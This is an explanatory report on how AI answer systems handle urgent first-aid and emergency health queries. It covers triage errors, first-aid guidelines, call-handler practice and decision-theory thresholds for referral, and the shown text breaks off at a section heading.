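# How AI answer systems should handle urgent first-aid and emergency queries

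## What is an emergency query, and who asks an AI one?

An AI answer system is a language model, usually connected to web search, that replies to a question with one written or spoken answer instead of a list of links. Examples include ChatGPT and the AI Overview that Google places above its ordinary search results. Very many people ask these systems about their health, and some ask during what may be an emergency, such as when a toddler has got into the medicine cupboard or a father has had a tight chest since breakfast and does not want a fuss.

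An emergency query is one where a delay of minutes or hours may harm the sender or someone near them. In cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping, there are only minutes to act. The person may need first aid (help that anyone can give before professionals take over), an ambulance, both, or neither, and the system often has only a line or two of text to judge from.

### How the system produces an answer

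Suppose a man types that one side of his wife's face has started to droop, which can be a sign of stroke. The model processes his message along with any earlier conversation, and it may search the web before answering. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, and the user can also choose search from a menu. For companies that build products on its models, OpenAI offers one interface in which the model always searches before replying and another in which the model decides whether to search. First aid changes slowly, so it isn't obvious that a question about it needs current information. Two people who ask much the same question may therefore get answers from different sources, one from web pages and the other from the model's training.

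If the system does search, it next retrieves web pages or stored documents for the model to use. The search engine often doesn't receive the user's own words. ChatGPT typically rewrites them into one or more targeted queries, then may send narrower ones after the first results come back. Google calls its version "query fan-out". In its example, a question about a weedy lawn leads the model to run parallel searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. For the drooping face, a fan-out might return pages on both stroke and Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that usually passes, and the mix would affect the answer.

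Location also matters because emergency numbers differ by country. ChatGPT estimates the user's location from their IP address, but a VPN can make this estimate wrong. Sharing the device's precise location is optional and off by default.

The model then writes its answer, usually with links to the pages behind it. OpenAI warns that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open the source and check. Someone giving first aid is unlikely to do this, especially if the answer is spoken, as it can be when ChatGPT searches the web in voice mode.

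### Triage and its two errors

Clinicians have established terms for the judgement the system has to make. Triage is sorting cases by how soon they need care, as when a hospital nurse takes a man with crushing chest pain ahead of a teenager with a sprained wrist. The disposition is the level of care chosen for a case, such as an ambulance now, a visit the same day or care at home. When a parent calls a nurse line about a feverish child and gets an appointment for that afternoon, the disposition is a same-day visit.

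Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an example from a test of ChatGPT Health, the health section that OpenAI added to its chatbot in January 2026. In an asthma case, the system identified early warning signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in that test, which the researchers published in February 2026. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the case needs, such as sending an otherwise healthy adult with a two-day-old cold to the emergency department.

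Under-triage is the more serious error because it can kill. Over-triage leads to a night in a waiting room and perhaps a large bill, and users may learn to ignore a system that often raises false alarms.

### Four kinds of query

In a named emergency, the sender knows that something is badly wrong and says so, for example "he is not breathing". The system can respond without making a diagnosis first. Its reply needs to be fast, correct and simple enough for a frightened person to follow.

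Far more often, people probably describe symptoms without recognizing the danger. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analyses logs of patients' conversations with an AI. Two thirds of the messages were about symptoms, and one patient wrote of recent tightness in the chest, which could be a strained muscle, anxiety or a failing heart. Alarming words don't reliably indicate an emergency either. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) assembled 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, and they quote a message that mentions "I can't breathe" between a runny nose and boredom. Taken literally, the phrase is a reason to call an ambulance, but in this message it reads more like a complaint about a blocked nose.

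OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia. The mother had suddenly lost vision, and her family blamed fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke and of a hypertensive crisis, meaning dangerously high blood pressure, and the mother went to hospital. OpenAI picked the story to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often such conversations end well. Because the two women were in different countries, a location estimate based on the daughter's internet address would have pointed to the wrong ambulance service.

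A self-harm or overdose crisis differs from other emergencies because the sender may be the person in danger and may not want help, as in "I've taken all my pills and I don't want anyone to know." In the United States, the usual referral for suicidal thoughts is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. An overdose also needs urgent medical help, whether or not it was intentional. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets by accident needs medical help but not the crisis line.

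Finally, the same words can come from someone with no emergency. A student revising for a first-aid exam might type "what to do if he is not breathing", and so might a novelist. Paruchuri and colleagues had to remove academic and fictional conversations from their collection before they could study real health seekers. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, for much of the sorting, and an expert who checked its choices found that about 85% of the conversations it kept belonged in the collection. The model had whole conversations to read, while a live system may have to judge from the opening message.

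### Five possible responses

The system can respond to any query in five basic ways. The table shows each response to a parent who writes that their daughter has swallowed some tablets.

| Response | What the system does | In the case of the tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Gives first-aid steps | Tells the parent to remove any tablets still in the mouth and not to make the child vomit |
| Ask | Puts a question to the user | Asks whether the child is awake and breathing normally |
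| Refer | Tells the user to call the emergency services or go to emergency care | Gives the number and tells the parent to ring it now |
| Hand over | Starts a call itself or connects the user to a person | Puts the parent through to a call handler, the person who answers emergency calls |
| Abstain | Declines to give medical advice or to show an AI answer | Replies that it cannot advise, or leaves only ordinary search links on the page |

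A single reply can combine several of these, for instance a referral followed by instructions for the wait.

If an AI system replies only with a question, the person may never answer it. In the logs behind *Directional AI Advice*, 81.5% of conversations consisted of one message and one reply, as did 55% of those collected by Paruchuri and colleagues. Many of those replies may have contained no question, so the numbers do not prove that people would leave one unanswered.

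A referral to a helpline is useful only if the number works. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested Google's AI search features with accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* reports that both features recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had been out of service since 2023. Google disputes the findings and says it could not reproduce them.

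Writers on AI and health use "escalate" for both referral and hand-over, but the difference matters a great deal to someone alone with a patient. After a referral, that person still has to leave the conversation, dial and explain everything again. After a hand-over, a human is on the line. A company that promises its chatbot escalates emergencies could mean either. These products can already act for users in other settings. For example, OpenAI lets some users complete a restaurant booking inside ChatGPT.

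### How many people ask

Two American surveys from 2026 found that about a third of adults use AI for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a form of triage. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) polled adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those users, 65% said that wanting quick or immediate advice was a major reason. In a May poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

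Older adults are the most likely to need an ambulance, but so far they are less likely than younger adults to ask a chatbot. Pew's figures for chatbot use are 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over. That gap may be closing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults 45 and older and first-time users.

People get AI health answers from search engines as well as chatbots. In KFF's spring poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year, and many of them will have seen an AI summary they did not ask for. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of American adults read Google's AI Overviews. When YouGov asked Americans where they turn first for health guidance, 24% named a search engine and 8% an AI tool. On these numbers,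 a worried person is at least as likely to see an AI answer at the top of a search page as in a chat window.

There is less evidence from outside the United States, but some of it comes from real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 5% and 12% of conversations were about health, depending on the country, and 15% to 18% of those were questions about symptoms. Some users asked on behalf of someone in their care. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The volunteers came from an online work platform and do not represent their countries, so the proportions are rough.

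### The 40 million figure

Much of the coverage of AI health advice cites the figure of 40 million, but often misapplies it. Mount Sinai states that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) also describes them as American adults.

OpenAI's January report counts more than 40 million people worldwide who bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported the figure correctly on 5 January, two days before ChatGPT Health launched. At the launch, OpenAI gave a weekly count of more than 230 million people with health and wellness questions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Both figures cover all of ChatGPT, so neither measures the audience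 of ChatGPT Health.

OpenAI's report also puts seven in ten American health conversations outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence of need at night than it sounds, because people who asked evenly round the clock would have about 63% of their conversations outside those hours, or 73% if weekends count as closed. A more useful figure is the 580,000 healthcare messages a week from parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, where a helper may be on their own for longer.

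### How many of these queries are emergencies

Nobody has published figures on what share of health queries come from live emergencies. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, describes medical knowledge of patients' own use of these tools as "next to nothing", which is fair on this point. The surveys covered symptoms and decisions about whether to see a doctor, categories that include everything from a rash to a heart attack. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted conversations by what users wanted to know, not by how soon they needed help. The companies could measure the share from their logs. OpenAI has counted messages about health insurance (1.6 to 1.9 million a week) and ranked the states by messages from places far from a hospital, but its report has no count of emergencies.

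If one in a thousand of the people who ask ChatGPT a health question each day were facing an emergency, that would be 40,000 people a day. At one in a hundred thousand, it would be 400. There isn't enough published evidence to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

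## What do first-aid guidelines and emergency call handlers tell a helper to do?

The obvious standard for an AI system's first-aid answer is the advice that resuscitation councils give the public. Most of it draws on the same evidence. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which includes councils from around the world, reviews the research, and regional councils turn its findings into instructions. The *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) describes the current European guidelines as a framework that each country puts into practice under its own laws. Resuscitation Council UK publishes a British version.

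*European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 First Aid* (Djärv, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tells every helper to check that the scene is safe, call the local emergency number as soon as possible, and use only equipment and medicines they have been trained to use. The safety check can change the whole answer. For example, someone who sees a friend struggling in a lake and has no training in water rescue should stay on land and hold out a pole, rope or float, because untrained rescuers drown too.

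Resuscitation Council UK adds that the caller should ideally use a speakerphone, especially when alone, to keep both hands free. It also allows an exception to the training rule when the emergency services direct a helper to use equipment that the helper has had little training on. An AI system can't assume that this exception extends to its own instructions.

### When to call and when to act first

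The general rule is to call early, but which step the call should be depends on the condition. The table follows the British guidelines, except for the timing of the call for heat stroke, which comes from Djärv and colleagues.

| Emergency | When to call | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cardiac arrest | At once | Gives CPR as the call handler instructs |
| Choking adult | After five back blows and five abdominal thrusts have failed | Encourages coughing; if that fails, gives up to five back blows, then up to five abdominal thrusts, and keeps alternating |
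| Life-threatening bleeding | At once | Presses hard on the wound and dresses it; uses a tourniquet on a limb if pressure fails |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | At once | Lays the person down, or lets them sit if breathing is hard; helps them use their adrenaline injector |
| Low blood sugar | If the person is unresponsive or does not improve | Gives 15–20 g of glucose by mouth, if the person is awake and can swallow |
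| Heat stroke | While starting to cool the person | Cools by the fastest means to hand, ideally cold water up to the neck |
| Stroke | As soon as the signs appear | Checks face, arms and speech |
| Suicidal thoughts | If the person has made concrete threats or plans | Asks directly, listens without judging, encourages other support |

CPR, or cardiopulmonary resuscitation, means pressing hard and fast on the chest, with rescue breaths if the helper can give them. People hold back because they fear hurting someone whose heart is still beating. Djärv and colleagues cite a review of 1,031 patients who received compressions without being in cardiac arrest. Nine had injuries such as broken ribs or internal bleeding, and 24 had symptoms such as chest pain afterwards. Leaving a cardiac arrest untreated is far worse, so the guidelines tell helpers to start CPR when they suspect one. Helpers should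 carry on until professionals take over, the person responds or they are too exhausted.

When someone is choking, the helper acts before calling because a complete blockage can stop the heart within a few minutes and a bystander can often clear it. In the largest observational study that Djärv and colleagues cite, bystanders made the first attempt in 643 cases and cleared the airway in 492, and 480 of those people survived. Starting with back blows worked more often than starting with abdominal thrusts and caused fewer injuries. A smaller Japanese study of people who reached an emergency department found a success rate of only 48%, perhaps because people who are quickly cured never get to hospital. If a second person is in the room, they can call straight away.

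Djärv and colleagues found no studies of people who choke while alone. This gap is a particular problem for AI systems, because a person who is choking and cannot speak can still type a question to one.

The guidelines also make no recommendation for or against the suction devices sold for choking. Six case series reported success in 595 of 610 cases, but most used data from the manufacturers, who tend to hear about successes more than failures. Unpacking and assembling a device takes time that a helper could spend on back blows.

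For bleeding, the order of treatment matters more than the timing of the call. The helper applies direct pressure first and uses a tourniquet only if a limb keeps bleeding despite the pressure, so an answer that starts with the tourniquet has the steps in the wrong order. The helper places the tourniquet 5 to 7 cm above the wound, avoiding joints, tightens it until the bleeding stops, writes down the time and leaves it on until a professional removes it. The evidence for tourniquets is mixed. Djärv and colleagues cite 29 newer studies that support their use, a 2025 meta-analysis that found no significant fall in deaths, and reports from Ukraine of avoidable injuries from tourniquets left on too long.

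For anaphylaxis, the emergency call is listed first, and the helper should then inject adrenaline into the outer thigh as soon as possible. If symptoms persist after five minutes, the person needs a second dose. Reactions to insect stings typically develop within 15 minutes and reactions to food within 30, according to Djärv and colleagues, so there may be little time to discuss whether a rash looks allergic.

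Low blood sugar is the clearest case for treating someone before calling an ambulance. A person with diabetes who suddenly becomes confused or behaves oddly may recover after a few glucose tablets or a small glass of juice, without needing an ambulance. If they haven't improved after 15 minutes, the helper gives the sugar again. Giving sugar to someone who is unresponsive is dangerous because it can block the airway or get into the lungs. If a user says their diabetic husband is "acting drunk", an AI system therefore has to ask whether he is awake and able to swallow, or give instructions for both cases.

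The guidelines' slogan for heat stroke is "cool first, transfer second", where "transfer" means moving the patient to hospital. Djärv and colleagues want the helper to call an ambulance while starting to cool the patient, so an answer that delayed the call until the patient had cooled down would be wrong. If nobody can take a core temperature, which needs a rectal thermometer, the helper continues cooling for 15 minutes or until the confusion clears, whichever comes first.

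The official guideline is inconsistent about water temperature. Its instructions give a range of 1 to 26 °C, but its discussion of the evidence gives 1 to 6 °C. A grader using the narrower range would mark down an answer that the instructions support. In practice, a helper uses whatever water is available, and the guideline suggests a child's paddling pool filled from a hose.

A helper can do little for a stroke except recognise it and call for help, because hospital treatments depend on speed. Helpers can use the FAST check (face drooping, arm weakness, slurred speech, time to call). Djärv and colleagues found no evidence that any one stroke checklist is better than the others. Adding a blood-sugar reading makes some of them more specific, which is useful when the patient also has diabetes.

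Suicidal thoughts are the only emergency in the table for which the guidelines tell the helper to talk with the person before calling for help. The helper asks how the person feels and why, whether they are thinking of suicide, and whether they have a plan (how, where and when). If there are concrete threats or plans, the helper tells the person that they are going to get help, then calls. Djärv and colleagues note that talking through suicidal ideas may lower the risk. These steps assume that the helper is with the person and can call on their behalf, but a person at risk who is typing to an AI system may not have anyone with them to do this.

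### What call handlers ask

A helper who calls at once reaches a trained call handler, whose first job in a cardiac arrest is to recognise it. The standard method is to ask two questions, which Semeraro, Schnaubelt and colleagues (2025) give in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 System Saving Lives* as "Is the person awake and alert?" and "Is (s)he breathing normally?" If the answer to both is no, the call handler treats the case as a cardiac arrest and starts giving CPR instructions.

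The word "normally" matters because many people go on gasping for a short while after the heart stops, which clinicians call agonal breathing. A caller who sees his father's chest heave and hears a snort will reasonably report that his father is breathing. He may then roll him into the recovery position, which is right for an unresponsive person only if they are breathing normally, not gasping. An AI system that takes "He's unconscious but breathing" at face value could therefore give the wrong instructions, which makes this query harder than the first section's "he is not breathing".

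Trained call handlers also misjudge whether someone is in cardiac arrest. Semeraro and colleagues cite a review of 47 observational studies in which call handlers recognised between 46% and 98% of cardiac arrests and correctly ruled out between 32% and 100% of other cases. Neither the choice of protocol nor the call handlers' level of education explained the variation, though the studies differed so much that comparisons are uncertain. In a later review of 62 studies, telling normal from abnormal breathing was a major difficulty, and no other method worked better than the two questions.

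### What they say, and how long it takes

Once a call handler suspects a cardiac arrest, they give the caller instructions to follow until the ambulance crew arrives. Across 33 observational studies, programmes that give callers such instructions were associated with better patient outcomes, although Semeraro and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as low or very low. After compressions have begun, the call handler asks whether a defibrillator, a device that can shock the heart back into rhythm, is at hand. If not, and several people are present, one person can go and look for a defibrillator.

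*Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* (Caplliure-Llopis, Bonet and colleagues, 2025) timed six staged cardiac arrest calls in the Valencia region of Spain. Six volunteers with no first-aid training rang the real emergency number from their homes, each with a manikin on the floor. The five nurses and one doctor who took the calls did not know the emergencies were simulated. They took between 50 seconds and 3 minutes 48 seconds to recognise the cardiac arrest.

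The time from the start of the call to the first compression ranged from 1 minute 30 seconds to 5 minutes 25 seconds. Three callers began within two minutes, and two took more than five. In the slowest call, the nurse recognised the arrest in under a minute and a half, and most of the delay came afterwards. According to Caplliure-Llopis and colleagues, the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without CPR, so the four-minute gap between the fastest and slowest calls matters a great deal. However, six calls to one centre, whose staff had no structured protocol, are weak evidence about other services.

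They also show that helpers often don't carry out instructions correctly. Every caller laid the manikin on its back as told, but only half placed their hands correctly, and only a third reached the recommended depth (5 to 6 cm) or kept to the recommended rate (100 to 120 compressions a minute). Half of the call handlers never mentioned depth, and nobody fetched a defibrillator.

An AI answer can easily include both numbers and get credit for them from a grader with a checklist, but a frightened person can't measure 5 cm with their palms. Semeraro and colleagues report that simpler wording, such as "Push as hard as you can", shows some promise. They also note that recorded instructions for using a defibrillator worked less well in simulations than a live call handler. Unlike on-screen text, a live call handler can respond to what they hear, such as the caller no longer counting.

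Call handlers in many countries also give first-aid instructions for emergencies other than cardiac arrest, such as bleeding, childbirth, choking and overdose. Birkun and Douma's *Non-Resuscitative Telecommunicator-Assisted First Aid* found only 22 studies of this practice from 2000 to 2024, all led from high-income countries. Eight used data from real calls and eight used simulations. Several found problems, including call handlers who departed from their protocols, and the effect on patients remains unclear. Later studies that compare AI systems with call handlers are therefore comparing them with a service whose benefit is uncertain for most conditions.

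### How nurses triage by telephone

People who ring a nurse line are often less sure how serious a symptom is than people who ring for an ambulance. The nurse opens a protocol for that symptom, which is a fixed list of questions that starts with the most dangerous possibilities. Each question has a disposition, meaning the level of care to recommend, and the first "yes" determines which one the caller is given. Many American nurse lines use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, which work this way.

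In a simplified version for a feverish toddler, the nurse first asks whether the child is struggling to breathe or very hard to wake. If so, she needs an ambulance now. If not, the nurse asks about a stiff neck or a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, either of which means she needs emergency care at once. The nurse then asks how long the fever has lasted and whether she is drinking, and the answers can lead to an appointment the same day or the next. If none of the answers calls for any of these, the nurse says the child can stay at home and lists the changes that should prompt another call.

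The protocol's order keeps an urgent sign from being lost among the other details a caller gives. A mother may start with her daughter's fever, the bug going round the nursery and the toast the girl ate, and mention only in passing that she is hard to wake. In a protocol, that last detail decides the response, and reassuring details such as the toast cannot outweigh it. A language model that weighs the whole message together has no such guarantee unless its developers build one in.

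One drawback is over-triage, because a cautious question at the top of the list will flag some children who only need sleep. The method also takes time and requires the caller to stay on the line. A nurse treats a symptom as absent only after asking about it, whereas someone typing a message may leave it out because they didn't think it mattered. Many conversations with an AI end after one reply, so a list of ten questions might well go unfinished. Software can still work through this kind of protocol, as a later section explains.

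### Where the right answer depends on place and date

The correct first aid for a snake bite depends on the snake. Britain's only native snake with dangerous venom is the adder. Resuscitation Council UK tells helpers to call 999, keep the person calm, hold the limb still and remove rings and tight clothing. It warns against pressure dressings, ice, heat, tourniquets, cutting the wound and sucking out the venom. However, Djärv and colleagues note that pressure combined with immobilisation may help after a bite from an elapid (the family that includes cobras) whose venom attacks the nerves without causing swelling. Australia has many such snakes, and first-aiders there learn to bandage the whole limb firmly.

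An AI system that knows the user's country will usually choose correctly between the two, but not always, because some Europeans keep dangerous foreign snakes as pets. A user in Leeds bitten by his pet cobra needs different advice from a walker bitten by a wild snake on the moors outside the city.

Guidelines also differ in smaller ways on common emergencies. For chest pain that seems to come from the heart, the recommended dose of aspirin is 300 mg in the British guidelines, 150 to 500 mg in the European ones and 162 to 325 mg in American first-aid advice, unless the person is allergic. An answer that recommends one American tablet of 325 mg fits the European and American ranges but exceeds the British dose. For a suspected opioid overdose, Djärv and colleagues let any helper give the antidote, naloxone, as a nasal spray but reserve the injector for people with training. Under the British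 version, helpers should have training for either. National laws also differ on whether members of the public may give naloxone.

Some first-aid advice has changed during the careers of many first-aiders. Older courses taught them to seal an open chest wound, often with a dressing taped down on three sides. A seal can trap air inside the chest until it squeezes the lungs and heart, and in 2015 ILCOR advised first-aiders against airtight dressings. The 2025 European instruction is to leave the wound open to the air. A helper with the right training may use a vented dressing, though the evidence for this comes largely from five studies in pigs.

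The American Heart Association long taught abdominal thrusts alone for choking adults. In 2025 it switched to repeated cycles of five back blows followed by five abdominal thrusts, in line with European guidelines. Pages with the old instruction will stay online for years, and a model trained before the change may have had little else in its training data.

The newest document may also not cover the question. Djärv and colleagues limited their 2025 guidelines to conditions that threaten life or could lead to cardiac arrest, so they dropped several topics from the 2021 edition, including cooling burns, knocked-out teeth and chemicals in the eye. They did not withdraw the earlier advice on these topics. A system limited to the 2025 text would not find advice on cooling a burn for a parent whose child has pulled a pan of hot water off the stove.

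Every sequence in the table above also assumes that professional help will come. Where help is hours away, first aid matters more and has to last longer, and "leave the tourniquet for a professional to remove" is much harder to follow. Semeraro and colleagues caution against judging access to care by a country's income. A large city in a poor country may offer excellent care for cardiac arrest, while an alpine valley or an offshore platform in a rich one may lack the basics, and a flood or a war can suddenly change what is available. They accept that standard guidelines sometimes do not apply and allow for separate recommendations in such places. ILCOR's list of essential equipment for these places still needs validation. For now, an AI system has much less official advice to draw on when the user is in a village without an ambulance than when the user is in Vienna.

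### What the European guidelines say about AI

The 2025 guidelines were the first European edition to include a recommendation on AI. Semeraro and colleagues conclude that AI and digital health tools could improve outcomes after cardiac arrest but "are not yet ready for routine clinical use", and would limit their use to research or controlled settings. ILCOR had graded no evidence on the subject, so Semeraro and colleagues reviewed 197 studies themselves. Most of these analysed existing records, and few tested a system in real use.

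The only randomised trial of AI for recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls found no significant improvement. Semeraro and colleagues attribute this to the software's many false alarms. The trial tested software that assists call handlers, who still have to decide whether to believe its alerts.

The recommendation can't easily be read as a judgment on chatbots, because the studies behind it deal mainly with predicting cardiac arrest, reading heart rhythms, coaching compressions and forecasting recovery. The council also approved the text in June 2025, several generations of models ago. Its advice is aimed at health services, which can limit a tool to trials. A company whose chatbot already receives these questions from the public can't control whether they arrive, and the guidelines don't cover how it should reply.

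## When should the system answer, ask, refer or decline?

When someone types "my stomach hurts", an AI system cannot know whether they have indigestion or a burst appendix. Any fixed reply will be wrong for some of the people who send that message. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, handles this by separately assessing how likely the sender is to need emergency care and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

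### The threshold for referral

Let p be the probability that a message comes from an emergency, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed emergency. If the system refers the sender, the chance that the trip was unnecessary is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't refer them, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Referral has the lower expected cost when

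p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for referral is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The system should then refer a man with a tight chest even if there is a 97% chance that he has only pulled a muscle. If a miss is only ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

Pauker and Kassirer developed the rule for doctors who must decide whether to treat a disease they haven't confirmed, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of ordering a test first. *The threshold model revisited* derives the rule from the four possible outcomes of treating or not treating a patient who does or doesn't have the disease. On this view, C_miss measures how much worse off the patient ends up without the referral than with it, rather than how severe the emergency is. A stroke patient ten minutes from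 a specialist hospital loses a great deal by staying at home. A patient with an equally severe stroke who lives two days from any hospital loses less, so the threshold for referring them is higher.

How heavily to penalize a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral depends on local conditions and on whose losses count. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for language models in Nigerian primary care, scores the same answers under several sets of penalties. Where hospitals have room, treating an emergency at the local clinic loses 50 points, and referring too many patients carries a small penalty. Where the larger hospitals are nearly full, referring a patient whom the clinic could have treated loses 8 points, and the penalty for missed emergencies is only moderate. A model could do well under one set and badly under the other with the same answers.

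### What models do when nobody states the costs

Any pattern of referrals implies a ratio of how bad a missed emergency is to how bad a false alarm is, even if the company that released the chatbot never chose one. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, worked out this ratio for six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by asking each model how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. A model that sends patients to hospital whenever its estimate passes 10%, for example, is acting as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. By default the models leaned towards caution, but by widely varying amounts, and a single model's ratio could shift with how much it reasoned before answering.

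The cases came from Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health, which caught about 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the threshold for sending a patient to hospital, rather than to a lack of medical knowledge. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the product, was good at telling the cases apart. The models in the study gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability of being an emergency than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%.

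Unnecessary referrals did not rise, although a lower threshold should produce at least a few more false alarms, so the default decisions were probably inconsistent as well as too strict. Yamin and colleagues also found that, at the same rate of false alarms, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than was possible using GPT-5-mini's probabilities, so a better threshold would not have fixed everything. They could not test the product because that version is no longer available. The 64 emergencies in their main analysis also appear to be only four cases in 16 variations each. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which has its own health chatbot.

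*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, March 2026) found that the chatbots ranked psychiatric cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

Stating a ratio in the prompt helps, but models don't always follow it. GPT-5.4 kept close to the ratios that Yamin and colleagues gave it, Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly changed. Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the share of actual emergencies among patients given a 10% chance might be quite different from 10%. The researchers therefore suggest that a hospital choose its ratio, run the model on cases reviewed by its own clinicians, and set the cut-off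 that minimises errors on those cases, weighted by that ratio.

### Why most alerts may be false

Even an accurate system will raise mostly false alarms if emergencies are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system receives a million health queries, 1% of them emergencies, and that it catches 95% of the emergencies and correctly clears 90% of the rest.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
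|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 9,500 | 99,000 | 108,500 |
| Not referred | 500 | 891,000 | 891,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 500 emergencies and sends 108,500 alerts, of which about 9% are for real emergencies. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. The odds of an emergency are 1 to 99 before the alert. An alert is 9.5 times as likely in an emergency as otherwise (95% versus 10%), so the odds become 9.5 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

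Whether this is a good system depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 99, the system's errors add up to 148,500 units, compared with 990,000 if it referred nobody. If a miss counts as only five units, the system's errors add up to 101,500, compared with 50,000 if it referred nobody, so the public would be better off without the referrals.

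The share of emergencies matters just as much. If one query in a thousand were an emergency, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. Test results can mislead here because emergencies made up 11% of the cases in the main analysis by Yamin and colleagues, and the share among real queries is unknown. In the invented example, the most useful improvement would be to clear 99% of the harmless queries instead of 90%, which would reduce the false alarms to 9,900 and make about half of all alerts real.

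### What a false alarm costs

False alarms cost American patients money. *Emergency Department Visits Exceed Affordability Threshold For Many Consumers With Private Insurance* (Schwartz, Rae and colleagues, 2022) found that people insured through large employers paid an average of $646 out of pocket for an emergency department visit in 2019. That average includes serious cases, so a visit for a false alarm may cost less, though someone without insurance may pay far more. If all 99,000 people with false alarms in the example went to hospital and paid that average, they would spend about $64 million in total.

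The harm to other patients is harder to estimate. Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues (2023), in *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients*, linked crowding in Finland to more deaths, which suggests that sending healthy people to hospital could lead to other patients' deaths. However, *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality* attributes crowding mainly to patients who already need admission and are waiting for a ward bed. Someone who goes home after a brief check doesn't need a ward bed, so each unnecessary visit probably does less harm than the crowding figures suggest, though this might not hold for a sudden wave of visits.

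Human triage makes errors in both directions, as calls to England's NHS 111 telephone line show. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, followed 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber from 2013 to 2017. Of the callers who reached an emergency department after NHS 111 sent an ambulance or told them to go, 9% did not need its facilities. Of those who went although NHS 111 had advised self-care or primary care, 37% were admitted to hospital. The 9% is not directly comparable with the 91% of false alerts in the invented example, because people who ring a health line are much more likely to be ill than people who type a health question, and because needing the department's facilities is a looser standard than having a true emergency.

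False alarms may also teach people to ignore warnings, and most of the research on this concerns tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast, found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. It concluded that worries about complacency "may be overblown".

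The casualty study deserves more weight than the surveys because it measured deaths, not what people reported doing. Even so, many people take shelter although about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. But an unnecessary trip to hospital is a greater burden than an hour in the basement, and users may be less forgiving of a chatbot than of the weather service. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, which can help maintain trust. For an AI system, this could mean giving a short reason with each referral, such as "This is often nothing serious, but I can't rule out a heart attack from here."

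### When a question is worth the delay

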